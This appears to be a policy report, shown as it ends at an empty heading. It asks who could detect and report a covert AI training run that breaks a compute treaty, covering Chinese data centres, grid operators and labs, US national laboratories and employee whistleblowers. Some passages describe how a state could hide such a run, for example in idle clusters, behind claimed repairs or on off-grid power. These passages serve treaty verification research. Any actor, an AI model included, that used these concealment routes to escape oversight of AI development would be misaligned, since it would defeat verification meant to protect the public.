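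Toolmakers would be cautious about reporting a breach in any case. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Hindustan Times reports that Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron depend on it even more. In 2024 most of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue came from state-owned companies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The Chinese government could therefore withdraw a large part of their orders at once, which rival private customers would find hard to do. Under decrees China adopted in 2026, foreign companies also risk heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could probably give inspectors its records without breaking a contract, but it would risk penalties if it refused to repair machines at a suspicious factory.

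Leniency would give a toolmaker that did not know what the chips were for no more reason to report than it would give Samsung. The treaty could instead require toolmakers to hand over their service records every year, wherever the machines are. ASML could then tell angry customers that Dutch law requires it to report on all of them.

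## China's data centres, electricity supply and AI laboratories

The organisations that house or power China's AI accelerators, or train models on them, are the most likely to notice a covert training run. Nearly all are Chinese, though many are private.

### Who builds and runs the data centres

The state telecom carriers China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom built many of China's AI data centres as an extension of their networks. SASAC, the body whose powers decided the CGN case, supervises all three. They reported a combined AI computing capacity of about 80 exaflops at the end of 2024. That is roughly the rated computing performance of 80,000 H100s, sixteen times what the covert run in the earlier examples would need. China Telecom has also trained its own language models on Chinese chips, so a single state-owned company can already build data centres, operate them and develop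 AI models.

City and provincial governments have opened well over a hundred smaller "intelligent computing centres", many of which use Huawei's Ascend processors. Officials hoped the centres would attract AI companies, but Chinese press reports in early 2025 described many as mostly idle. Idle machines suit a covert training run because using them would displace no paying customers.

Sugon, a supercomputer maker whose largest shareholder belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, opened a computing cluster in July 2026. It can hold more than 100,000 processors, according to Global Times. Its chips, storage and networking are all Chinese designs, so foreign vendors have little reason to visit.

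Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu run large data centres. Alibaba promised in early 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. These companies also rent computing power to smaller laboratories, so a cloud firm may know about a run that it did not order. Private owners often receive public money, however. A Reuters review of tenders, in Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), found that AI data centres had received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. Most of the country's data centres had received some.

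In September 2026, Huawei said it had shipped more than 1,000 of its AI systems, each made up of hundreds of chips, to more than 370 customers, according to Mint. Only the independent customers would count as possible informers on a treaty breach.

### The order against foreign chips

The best evidence that Beijing can dictate what a private data centre contains is an order it has never published. On 5 November 2025 Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. In the preceding weeks, regulators had told centres less than 30% complete to remove their foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide case by case on projects further along. The order therefore probably dates from October 2025.

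The two people did not name the agency responsible for the order, and it was unclear whether the order covered the whole country or only some provinces. Neither the NDRC nor the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, answered Reuters' questions. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the order as in force. But the entry relies on press reports and dates from the day of the Reuters story, so it does not independently confirm the order.

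Later sales are consistent with this account but don't prove it. According to figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026, which Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, government agencies, telecoms providers and internet companies were adopting the types of accelerator in which Huawei and three other Chinese suppliers have 95% of sales. One of Reuters' sources also described a private technology company that had to suspend a data centre project in the north-west before breaking ground. The company had taken state money for the project and planned to fill the data centre with Nvidia chips.

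### DeepSeek in Inner Mongolia

DeepSeek, a private laboratory in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, is planning one of the largest known sites for Huawei's processors. Bloomberg's sources say it will be in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometres north-west of Beijing. Lenta.ru's *DeepSeek построит гигантский дата-центр во Внутренней Монголии* (2026) relays that DeepSeek wants to add one gigawatt of capacity there, partly in its own buildings and partly in space rented from other operators. Some of it should open by the end of 2027 or early 2028.

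DeepSeek's plan includes at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Neither company has confirmed this, according to Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* reports that delivery could take more than a year and that DeepSeek meant to use the chips mainly to run finished models.

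If each of the 160,000 chips matches half an H100, together they would equal about 80,000 H100s. A covert run needing the equivalent of 5,000 H100s would use about 6% of that capacity. DeepSeek could tell its customers that the missing capacity was under repair.

Buying 160,000 of the chips would also cost 40 billion yuan ($6 billion) at the September price of about 250,000 yuan each, though a buyer of that size might get a discount. DeepSeek's first round of outside funding in 2026 raised a little over 50 billion yuan. A private laboratory that builds at this scale soon needs very large investors, and in China many of those are state institutions.

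Several organisations would know a good deal about the site. Huawei would deliver the processors and help install them, the landlords would see their tenant's machines, and the local authorities would issue the permits. An independent database of these permits already lists projects in Ulanqab by more than a dozen companies. Outsiders can therefore learn about the buildings without an informer, but not what work is done inside them.

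### What a grid company learns

The owner of a large data centre has to request a connection from a grid company long before the data centre opens. State Grid serves more than 1.1 billion people, and China Southern Power Grid serves five southern provinces, including Guangdong, where Huawei has its headquarters. A connection request gives the applicant's name, the location, the amount of power, the date, and whether the customer wants a second line in case the first fails. A request for a large and unusually reliable supply in a remote place suggests a data centre.

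Huawei's 384-processor system from 2025 draws roughly 560 kilowatts, or about 1.5 kilowatts for each Ascend 910C. Matching 5,000 H100s would take 6,300 of these processors, which would need about 9 megawatts, or perhaps 11 with cooling. The grid company would have to plan a high-voltage connection for that load.

Once the site is running, its meter records a load curve, the power it draws over time, typically in 15-minute intervals. Data centres that answer users' requests are busiest while people are awake, but a training run keeps the load nearly flat, day and night, for weeks. Its processors also calculate and exchange results in sync, so their power demand rises and falls together every few seconds. A 15-minute average hides that pattern, and the company would need faster instruments at the substation to see it.

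A flat load curve is weak evidence by itself, because Ulanqab's metal furnaces also run around the clock and a data centre can fill its quiet hours with other work. The grid company also cannot distinguish one forbidden run from many smaller ones that the treaty allows. At a one-gigawatt site, 11 megawatts is about 1% of the load, and hot weather could change cooling demand by more than that.

A government could also keep some of the power off the public grid. Since May 2025 Chinese rules have allowed a wind or solar farm to supply a single customer over a dedicated line, though most data centre operators would still want the grid as a backup.

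State Grid could hardly report what it knows. The central government appoints its leaders, and the European Commission's reasoning about CGN covered central state firms in the energy industry. State Grid could lose assets abroad, where it owns about a quarter of the Portuguese and Greek transmission companies and 35% of the holding company behind Italy's main energy networks. But the state would bear that loss, and it would have ordered the breach and could compensate State Grid. State Grid's senior managers also live in China and have no protection from retaliation. China Southern has minority shareholders, but they are also part of the state (Guangdong and Hainan provinces and the state insurer China Life).

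DeepSeek's site would depend on neither company, because Ulanqab gets its electricity from Inner Mongolia Power, which the regional government owns. This makes little difference if Beijing orders the breach, because the central leadership also appoints the region's leaders. It matters more if the region hides a run from Beijing, because the company holding the load curve would belong to the government hiding the run.

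### Who owns the laboratories

Private companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and the smaller firms Moonshot AI and Z.AI, made most of China's best-known models. The state also runs laboratories, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city backed from its start in 2020, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Both publish their own models.

A third state body, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, has already worked with a supply chain that was close to fully state-controlled. In 2021 it and Huawei trained a language model with 200 billion parameters, or weights, on 2,048 Ascend processors in the laboratory's own cluster. One foreign company, TSMC, had supplied an essential part, the processors' dies, but it had no way of knowing about the training run.

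State investors have also put money into private laboratories. DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan at a valuation above $50 billion. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* describes terms that kept the founder, Liang Wenfeng, in control. Investors such as Tencent and the battery maker CATL had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, where they have no votes and must keep their money for at least five years. The state's AI investment fund was the only investor allowed to invest in DeepSeek directly and vote. The fund paid about $150 million and is free to sell its stake, according to Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*.

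At a valuation of $50 billion, that buys about 0.3% of the company, far too little to outvote Liang. The exemption is more significant than the size of the stake because the state got terms that Tencent could not. Some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions then joined a second round of nearly $16 billion in October 2026, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

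### How the government directs private firms

Ownership explains only part of the state's influence, and the evidence for other means of influence varies in quality. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all have Party committees, but outsiders can rarely see what these committees decide. In 2018, after regulators closed ByteDance's joke-sharing app, the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to strengthen Party work in the company. This is better evidence of the regulators' power than of the Party committee's.

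Special management shares, often called golden shares, give the state a tiny stake with unusual rights. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration later took a similar stake in an Alibaba unit. Both units dealt with online media, so the shares probably serve mainly to supervise content. No public evidence connects them with decisions about training AI models, although a state-appointed director could learn of a large project.

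China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support intelligence work and to keep secret whatever they learn of it. Chinese courts can sentence someone who passes state secrets to foreigners to life in prison, or to death in the gravest cases. No public case shows the government using the intelligence law against an AI laboratory, but the secrecy rule would keep such a case hidden.

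Procurement provides firmer evidence because it has changed what companies do. Besides the order on state-funded centres, Beijing requires Chinese companies to seek approval before importing the Nvidia chips that American rules still allow, as Baptista and Pan report. The government can therefore decide which private laboratories get the better hardware.

American press reports in March 2025 said that DeepSeek had collected some employees' passports and that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. These reports relied on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek had its own reason to hold passports, which was to stop rivals from hiring its staff. Whatever the reason, an executive who cannot travel has little chance to meet a foreign inspector in private.

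Despite these powers, private laboratories have not always done what the government wanted. According to a Financial Times report of August 2025, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend processors. Huawei sent engineers, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run and went back to Nvidia for training, keeping Ascend for running the finished model. DeepSeek could do this openly because the government also wanted it to produce a good model. The government would gain nothing similar from a laboratory refusing to take part in a covert run.

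### Training on Nvidia and on Chinese chips

Nvidia still sold more accelerators in China than any other company in the first half of 2026. IDC's figures, as Baptista and Pan give them, are:

| Supplier | Accelerators shipped in China, January to June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| All suppliers | 2,008,000 | 100% |

Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44% in a year, and its share for all of 2025 was 55%, according to Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor*. In late 2025 Nvidia had put its Chinese share at zero, but it may have meant only its current advanced products, while IDC counts every accelerator that arrives.

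Chip counts are also a poor measure of computing power. IDC did not identify the Nvidia models or say whether it included smuggled chips. Nvidia's H20, which it designed to comply with American rules, has about 15% of an H100's rated computing power, while an H200 has about the same as an H100. The 678,000 Nvidia chips could therefore be equivalent to between 100,000 and nearly 700,000 H100s, or more if many were smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Huawei's 572,000 chips would be equivalent to between 290,000 and 460,000 H100s, depending on the mix of 950s and 910Cs.

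Chinese laboratories have preferred Nvidia's chips for training, and not only for their speed. The laboratories wrote much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and have to adapt it to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, to use Huawei's chips. Faults and delays also matter more in training, because thousands of processors have to wait for the slowest. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, distinguishes pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data, from post-training, which is lighter and teaches the model to follow instructions. In mid-June, none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips.

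DeepSeek had the same trouble with a later flagship model as with R2. It tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, found the results too weak and moved some training to Nvidia chips, allegedly smuggled, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*. The model is probably V4, which came out in April 2026. DeepSeek had delayed V4 for months to rework its software for Ascend, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. In June the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, as James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This was real progress, but it did not include pre-training, the hardest stage.

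On 30 June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which it said it had trained entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, using more than 35 trillion tokens (word fragments) of data. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) describes the model as equal in size to DeepSeek's flagship. Meituan's own figures show it beating Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on some programming tests, but The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* finds it well behind on several others. Calling it a frontier model is therefore generous, but it is close enough to the frontier to matter for a treaty.

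Meituan did not name the chipmaker, but it has invested in two candidates, Moore Threads and MetaX, according to CNA's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. China Economic Review's *China's Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026) reports that Meituan made the model free to download a week later, and that Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX confirmed that their hardware supports it. Outsiders can use the download to test how well the model performs, but not to check which chips trained it, because the weights contain no record of that.

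If the claim is true, the size of the run can be estimated. A model of this type uses only some of its weights for each token, and

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights in use × tokens

Meituan announced that it trained LongCat-2.0 on 35 trillion tokens. If the model uses about 50 billion weights at a time, a guess based on similar models, the training run took about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit in the draft treaty.

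Suppose each of the 50,000 chips matches an Ascend 950, rated at about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and runs at 30% of that speed. In 2025, Huawei's engineers reported reaching 30% when they trained a model of 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascends. The whole cluster would then need 16 days for the calculation, and 5,000 of the chips would need a little over five months. A government that could keep 5,000 Chinese chips working reliably could therefore do the calculation in secret.

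Leading laboratories still trained largely on Nvidia chips in September 2026, according to The Straits Times. DeepSeek may change this. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that the company plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main hardware for training its next model. Bloomberg had earlier reported that DeepSeek did not plan to train on the 950DT, so either the plan changed or DeepSeek means to train V5 on other 950 chips. Two earlier attempts went badly, so the plan is weak evidence of what DeepSeek will achieve.

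Nvidia could safely report a breach because its managers are in California, but like Samsung, it could mainly provide evidence of what China has bought.

### Separate companies, or independent ones

The table applies the tests of an independent party to a breach that Beijing has ordered.

| Organisation | Could managers report without Beijing's approval? | Would it bear its own penalty? | Is it safe from retaliation? |
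|---|---|---|---|
| State Grid | No | Hardly, as the state owns it | No |
| State telecom carriers | No | Partly, through minority shareholders | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Alibaba, ByteDance | Doubtful | Yes, including foreign investors and customers | No |
| Foreign landlord of a Chinese laboratory | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

Private firms differ from state firms mainly in what they could lose. Global investors own most of ByteDance, Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and both companies earn money abroad. A treaty could offer to spare those interests.

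Retaliation could easily outweigh the offer. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, which was due to raise more than $34 billion. The following April Alibaba paid a competition fine of 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). The regulators had legal grounds for both actions, and Ant's lending carried risks. Even so, any executive thinking of reporting a secret state project to foreigners would remember what followed Ma's speech, a much smaller offence.

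China's private laboratories and cloud firms are separate companies, but they would not act independently if Beijing ordered a treaty breach. If one of them broke the rules on its own, its rivals would have a competitive reason to report it to Beijing.

Foreign data-centre owners are better placed to report a treaty breach than any Chinese firm. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres to gain access to Nvidia chips. The owner of such a data centre knows who the tenant is, how many machines there are and how much power they draw, and the owner's managers live outside China. A treaty could require these owners to report large training runs, but a government that wanted to hide a run would keep it at home on machines it already controls.

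## Government laboratories in the United States and other state programmes

The United States has 17 national laboratories under its Department of Energy. They design nuclear weapons, run particle accelerators and operate some of the world's fastest computers. The government pays for them and owns most of what they use, but it hires universities, companies and non-profit organisations to manage them and employ their staff. The National Energy Technology Laboratory is the only one without a contractor, according to Wikipedia's *United States Department of Energy national laboratories*. At the other 16, an organisation separate from the government would therefore know about a covert AI run.

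### Who runs a national laboratory

The US Army created this arrangement during the Second World War to recruit scientists for the atomic bomb, and Congress kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. The government sets the research goals and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor manages the daily work. Stanford University runs the SLAC laboratory in California, and a company belonging to the University of Chicago runs Argonne in Illinois. UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the non-profit research organisation Battelle, runs Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

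Contractors earn little from running the laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* puts the average fee at the ten laboratories of its science office below 1% of their operating budgets. At a laboratory that spends $2.5 billion a year, roughly the size of Oak Ridge, a fee at that rate would be less than $25 million. A treaty fund could replace that fee if a contractor lost it for reporting a breach, which would cost much less than compensating a chipmaker for losing its Chinese sales.

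The contractor could still lose the laboratory. The department considers its ability to replace a contractor without much disruption an advantage of the system. The University of California had run Los Alamos since 1943, but after a series of security and management failures, the department opened the contract to competition. A new company took over in 2006, with the university as only one of its partners. Battelle could lose more than its share of Oak Ridge, because it has also run Pacific Northwest National Laboratory since 1965.

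### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy leads it. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and that companies have promised another $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to their models.

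Officials have compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project, but it is much more loosely organised. The department chose 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals, and the teams usually keep ownership of their inventions, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Most of the work is ordinary science. The latest large awards, worth $159 million, pay for work including computer models of a fusion device and new ways to extract rare-earth elements, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*.

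The laboratories also rely on private AI developers. MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* describes researchers using Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and tests changes to computer code, to improve scientific programs in days instead of months. Genesis does not seem to include training a frontier model, but its new computers would be large enough to break a treaty.

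| Computer | Laboratory | Accelerators | Main suppliers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X | AMD, HPE | Opened in November 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD | AMD, HPE | Due in 2028 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia, Oracle | Planned for 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia | Nvidia, Oracle | In development |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Nvidia, HPE | Planned |

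The plans for Argonne's two computers have changed since the department announced them. UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle* said in October 2025 that both would use Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By May 2026 Nvidia described Solstice as having 100,000 newer Vera Rubin chips, according to daily.dev's summary of a talk. Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* still placed both systems in the early stages of development that summer. Even with 100,000 Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, Solstice would equal about 250,000 H100s. A covert run that needed 5,000 H100s would use 2% of that capacity.

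The Los Alamos computers would suit a secret project better. HPE is building both for the NNSA, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, and one of them, Mission, will handle classified weapons work (NNSA, 2026). Mission's staff will already hold security clearances, and few outsiders will know what it is calculating.

### Lux and its suppliers

Lux is the first large computer the department has added for Genesis. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, each of its accelerators performs 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵, so Lux has the computing power of roughly 10,000 H100s. If it trained a model in 16-bit numbers at half its rated speed, it would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days.

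AMD helped to pay for Lux, and about half of Lux's 3.5 million server-hours a year are for AMD and for companies or public bodies that buy time. The minimum purchase is 175,000 server-hours over six months. On the same assumptions, that is enough for about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a private customer could break the draft treaty on a government computer with the smallest allocation on sale. UT-Battelle, which operates Lux, would know which customer it was.

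AMD knows more about Lux than most chip designers know about their products after a sale, because it will use part of the machine for its own development and help partners adapt their programs. Its managers are in California and its shareholders would bear any penalty, but it needs export licences from the US government to sell its better accelerators in China. HPE, which assembled Lux, also built Frontier and El Capitan, two of the department's largest computers, and expects to supply Discovery, Mission and Vision. The government could therefore hurt HPE by choosing another builder.

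The supply chain then leaves the United States. TSMC makes the logic dies for the MI355X, and AMD has named Samsung and Micron as the series' HBM suppliers. Each accelerator carries eight HBM stacks, so Lux needed about 32,000, a small order for companies that sell millions. Neither the memory makers nor TSMC would know which accelerators went to Oak Ridge.

These foreign companies are also less protected against Washington than against Beijing. North American customers provided about 70% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, and Taiwan buys most of its imported weapons from the United States. Samsung has a chip factory in Texas and is building another, and South Korea depends on its military alliance with the United States. TSMC could report a Chinese breach with American support, but if it reported an American breach it would risk losing its largest customers, and Taiwan's government might ask it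 to stay silent.

The electricity comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a corporation that the federal government has owned since 1933. The president appoints its directors with the Senate's consent, and in 2025 Trump dismissed so many of them that the board could not make major decisions for months. TVA is therefore under government control, like China's State Grid. It would also learn little about Lux from its meters, because Lux's accelerators draw at most about 6 megawatts, or perhaps 9 with the rest of the system and cooling, while Frontier can draw more than 20 on the same site.

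The table assumes that Washington has ordered a classified run on Lux.

| Organisation | What it would know | Could managers report without Washington's approval? | Would it bear its own penalty? | Is it safe from retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT-Battelle | The user and the size of the run | No | A little | No |
| AMD | Possibly the run itself | No | Yes | No |
| HPE | The hardware and some repairs | Only on unclassified sales | Yes | No |
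| TSMC | Dies sold to AMD | Yes | Only if it knew the purpose | Partly |
| Samsung | Memory sold to AMD | Yes | Only if it knew the purpose | Partly |
| TVA | The laboratory's power use | No | Hardly | No |

Lux would currently be a poor place for such a run. Its security controls allow export-controlled data but not classified work, and many outside scientists share the machine. A government that moved the work to a more secure computer would also avoid those witnesses.

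### How secrecy rules silence a contractor

American classification rules cover information that the government owns, produces or controls, including a company's work under a classified contract. The company needs a facility clearance to take the contract, and the managers and staff who see the information need personal clearances. The government can withdraw either. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a board hearing appeals from federal employees could not review the reasons for denying a clearance, and courts have since been reluctant to question such decisions. A firm that loses its clearance loses all its classified business, even if it never broke a contract.

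Disclosing defence secrets to someone not entitled to receive them is also a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Foreign treaty inspectors would not be entitled to receive them unless the law that put the treaty into effect gave them that right. A promise of immunity from the treaty body would not protect a whistleblower in an American court, so each member would need to write the exception into its own law beforehand.

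A company without a government contract has more freedom to disclose its work, but the law can impose secrecy on private research too. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. No American law treats AI this way, though Congress could pass one. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application, and about 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years. An AI laboratory can avoid these orders by not applying for a patent.

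A private owner can do little when its dispute with the government is secret, as the internet company Yahoo found in 2007. The US government ordered it to hand over foreign users' communications without individual warrants. Yahoo refused and argued before a secret court that the order was unconstitutional. It lost, and began to comply after the government asked for a fine of $250,000 for each day of further delay. Yahoo lost its appeal in 2008, and the government did not release most of the case papers until 2014.

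Yahoo could at least argue its case before judges, and American companies do better when a dispute is public. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against it. A Chinese company could hardly have done the same. But the decision Anthropic contested was public, and a laboratory that sued over a covert run would probably have to do so in closed proceedings.

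Congress is a more promising source of reports than most contractors. It controls the money and does not always agree with the president. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office, FedScoop reports, and a Senate committee has proposed about $468 million for Genesis instead. A secret programme would appear in a classified part of the budget that some members can read. The constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in congressional debates, so one who learned of a breach could announce it there. Presidents have responded to this risk by telling very few members. For the most sensitive covert operations, the law lets the president inform only eight.

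### Proposals for a single national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It proposed long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for their supplies. The companies would remain separate, but the contracts could bring all of them under the same secrecy rules and so limit their freedom to report a treaty breach.

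In the earlier invented example, five independent parties gave a 47% chance of detection. If those parties were laboratories and secrecy cut each one's chance of reporting from 10% to 1%, the total chance of detection would be about 14%, lower than with a single independent party. A treaty body should therefore give more weight to the terms of the contracts than to the number of contractors.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the American consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) asked how a national project to build superintelligence could work. They interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year and left open whether the government should nationalise the laboratories or hire them. Nationalisation would replace several companies with one, and the chance that a laboratory would report a treaty breach would fall to nearly zero. Their main concern was Chinese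 spying, and they wanted new data centres with security built in from the start.

Several of the weaknesses Harris and Harris describe are useful for detecting treaty breaches. American data centres depend on Chinese factories for key components, and most AI chips come from Taiwan. Harris and Harris fear that China could use the components for surveillance or sabotage. A Chinese component maker could also report a large secret order without fear of Washington, and Beijing would probably reward it. Other governments might dismiss the report as propaganda unless the company had delivery records to support it. Moving production to the United States would remove this source, though Harris and Harris expect the move to take years.

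They also found that some laboratories were already hard to see into, and a former researcher told them that laboratories tried to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. They want the project to be supervised, however, and propose checks similar to those on the use of nuclear weapons, so that no one person or group could control the technology alone. More people would then know about a covert run, but all of them would be Americans bound by American secrecy law.

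In 2025 William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, suggested a different model, an international AI project patterned on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States founded with other countries in 1964. The United States could hold the largest share, while its partners had votes and access to the results. Such a project would have more independent parties than a national one, because a partner government could refuse to keep a breach secret and Washington could not arrest its officials. It would protect outsiders less well, because the partners might agree to hide a larger training run than the treaty allowed if they all stood to gain from it.

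Genesis is closer to the commission's proposal than to nationalisation, since private companies supply the technology and the government coordinates them. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the government will not design or build the largest machines itself, according to GovCIO Media. While that policy lasts, a secret project would need help from AMD, Nvidia or one of their rivals.

### The government's shares in Intel

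An American project that wanted to avoid foreign foundries would probably turn to Intel, which makes advanced logic chips in Arizona and Oregon. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. Of that sum, $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the Defense Department. The government received no board seat and promised to vote with the directors, with some exceptions. It can buy another 5% at a fixed price if Intel gives up majority control of its foundry business.

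The US government has less formal control over Intel than the Chinese state has over SMIC, but Trump influenced Intel even before the government owned any of it. Two weeks before the deal, he publicly demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Tan kept his job after a meeting at the White House.

If Intel made the dies for a national project, no foreign foundry could count them. TSMC's new factories in Arizona would be a partial substitute for Intel, because their managers live within reach of American police even though the company's headquarters is in Taiwan. The project would depend on foreign-made memory for longer, because Micron, the only American maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), has produced it mainly in Taiwan and Japan.

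### France, Russia and Abu Dhabi

Other governments own much of their AI supply chains too, but none of the three in the table makes its own advanced accelerators.

| State | Laboratory | Data centre | Power supply | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | CEA, a state research agency | CEA, with European partners | EDF, state-owned | AMD design, made by TSMC |
| Russia | Sberbank, majority state-owned | Sberbank | Mostly state-controlled companies | Mainly Nvidia designs, made by TSMC |
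| Abu Dhabi | Technology Innovation Institute, state-owned | Khazna, controlled by the state-backed company G42 | State-owned companies | Mainly Nvidia designs, made by TSMC |

France's chain looks similar to China's in ownership, and the French state agreed in 2025 to buy Bull, which builds its supercomputers. But France will run its largest new computer, Alice Recoque, with money from EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating states, and those partners would expect to know how it is used. Another EuroHPC project, LUMI in Finland, is spending €387.8 million on a Bull computer with AMD chips that should start operating in 2027, according to Rißka's *LUMI AI Factory*.

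Abu Dhabi depends on American permission as well as American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. American officials and suppliers therefore have an ongoing reason to ask where the chips are. Whether they report a breach might depend on relations between the two governments, because Washington could choose to overlook a breach by a close partner.

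Russia shows that a country can import all its accelerators and still have few foreigners in a position to report a breach. Nvidia stopped selling there directly in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and chips have since arrived through intermediaries. Nvidia may know that a distributor in a third country sold them, but it has no staff on site and no service contract. The intermediaries know more, but to report anything they would have to admit to breaking sanctions.

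## Employees as the remaining informers

When a state controls the whole AI supply chain, no independent company is left to report a treaty breach, but employees still could. A government that owns every organisation in a covert run still needs engineers, technicians, guards and officials to carry it out. For a hidden data centre, Baker and colleagues list the potential informers as the researchers, the officials who gave the order, the builders, the maintenance and security staff, the suppliers' employees, and the people who handle finance, purchasing and contracts.

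Leniency cancels a penalty that a company would otherwise face. An engineer in a state programme rarely expects such a penalty, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves each country to enforce the rules on its own territory, and a government that ordered a training run will not prosecute people for obeying. An amnesty would matter to the engineer only if other countries threatened to arrest participants who travelled abroad. The main danger comes from the engineer's own government, so a treaty has to offer informers protection more than amnesty.

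The race to report also disappears. A company that keeps quiet risks a heavy fine if another company talks first, but an engineer who keeps quiet while a colleague talks loses at most a reward. A treaty body could revive the race by paying only the first informer, though it would then give the second and third, who could confirm the story, less reason to come forward. An employee will report, roughly, if

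reward + relief of conscience > chance of being identified × (own punishment + harm to relatives)

Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula separates the factors a treaty could change. Asylum reduces the informer's own punishment, and anonymity reduces the chance of being identified. Relatives who stay behind are harder to protect. In 2018 China stopped two American citizens, Victor and Cynthia Liu, from leaving while it was looking for their father, a former bank executive accused of fraud. Their family said the authorities were using them to make him return. The siblings got home in September 2021.

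### The secrecy of the Shenzhen EUV project

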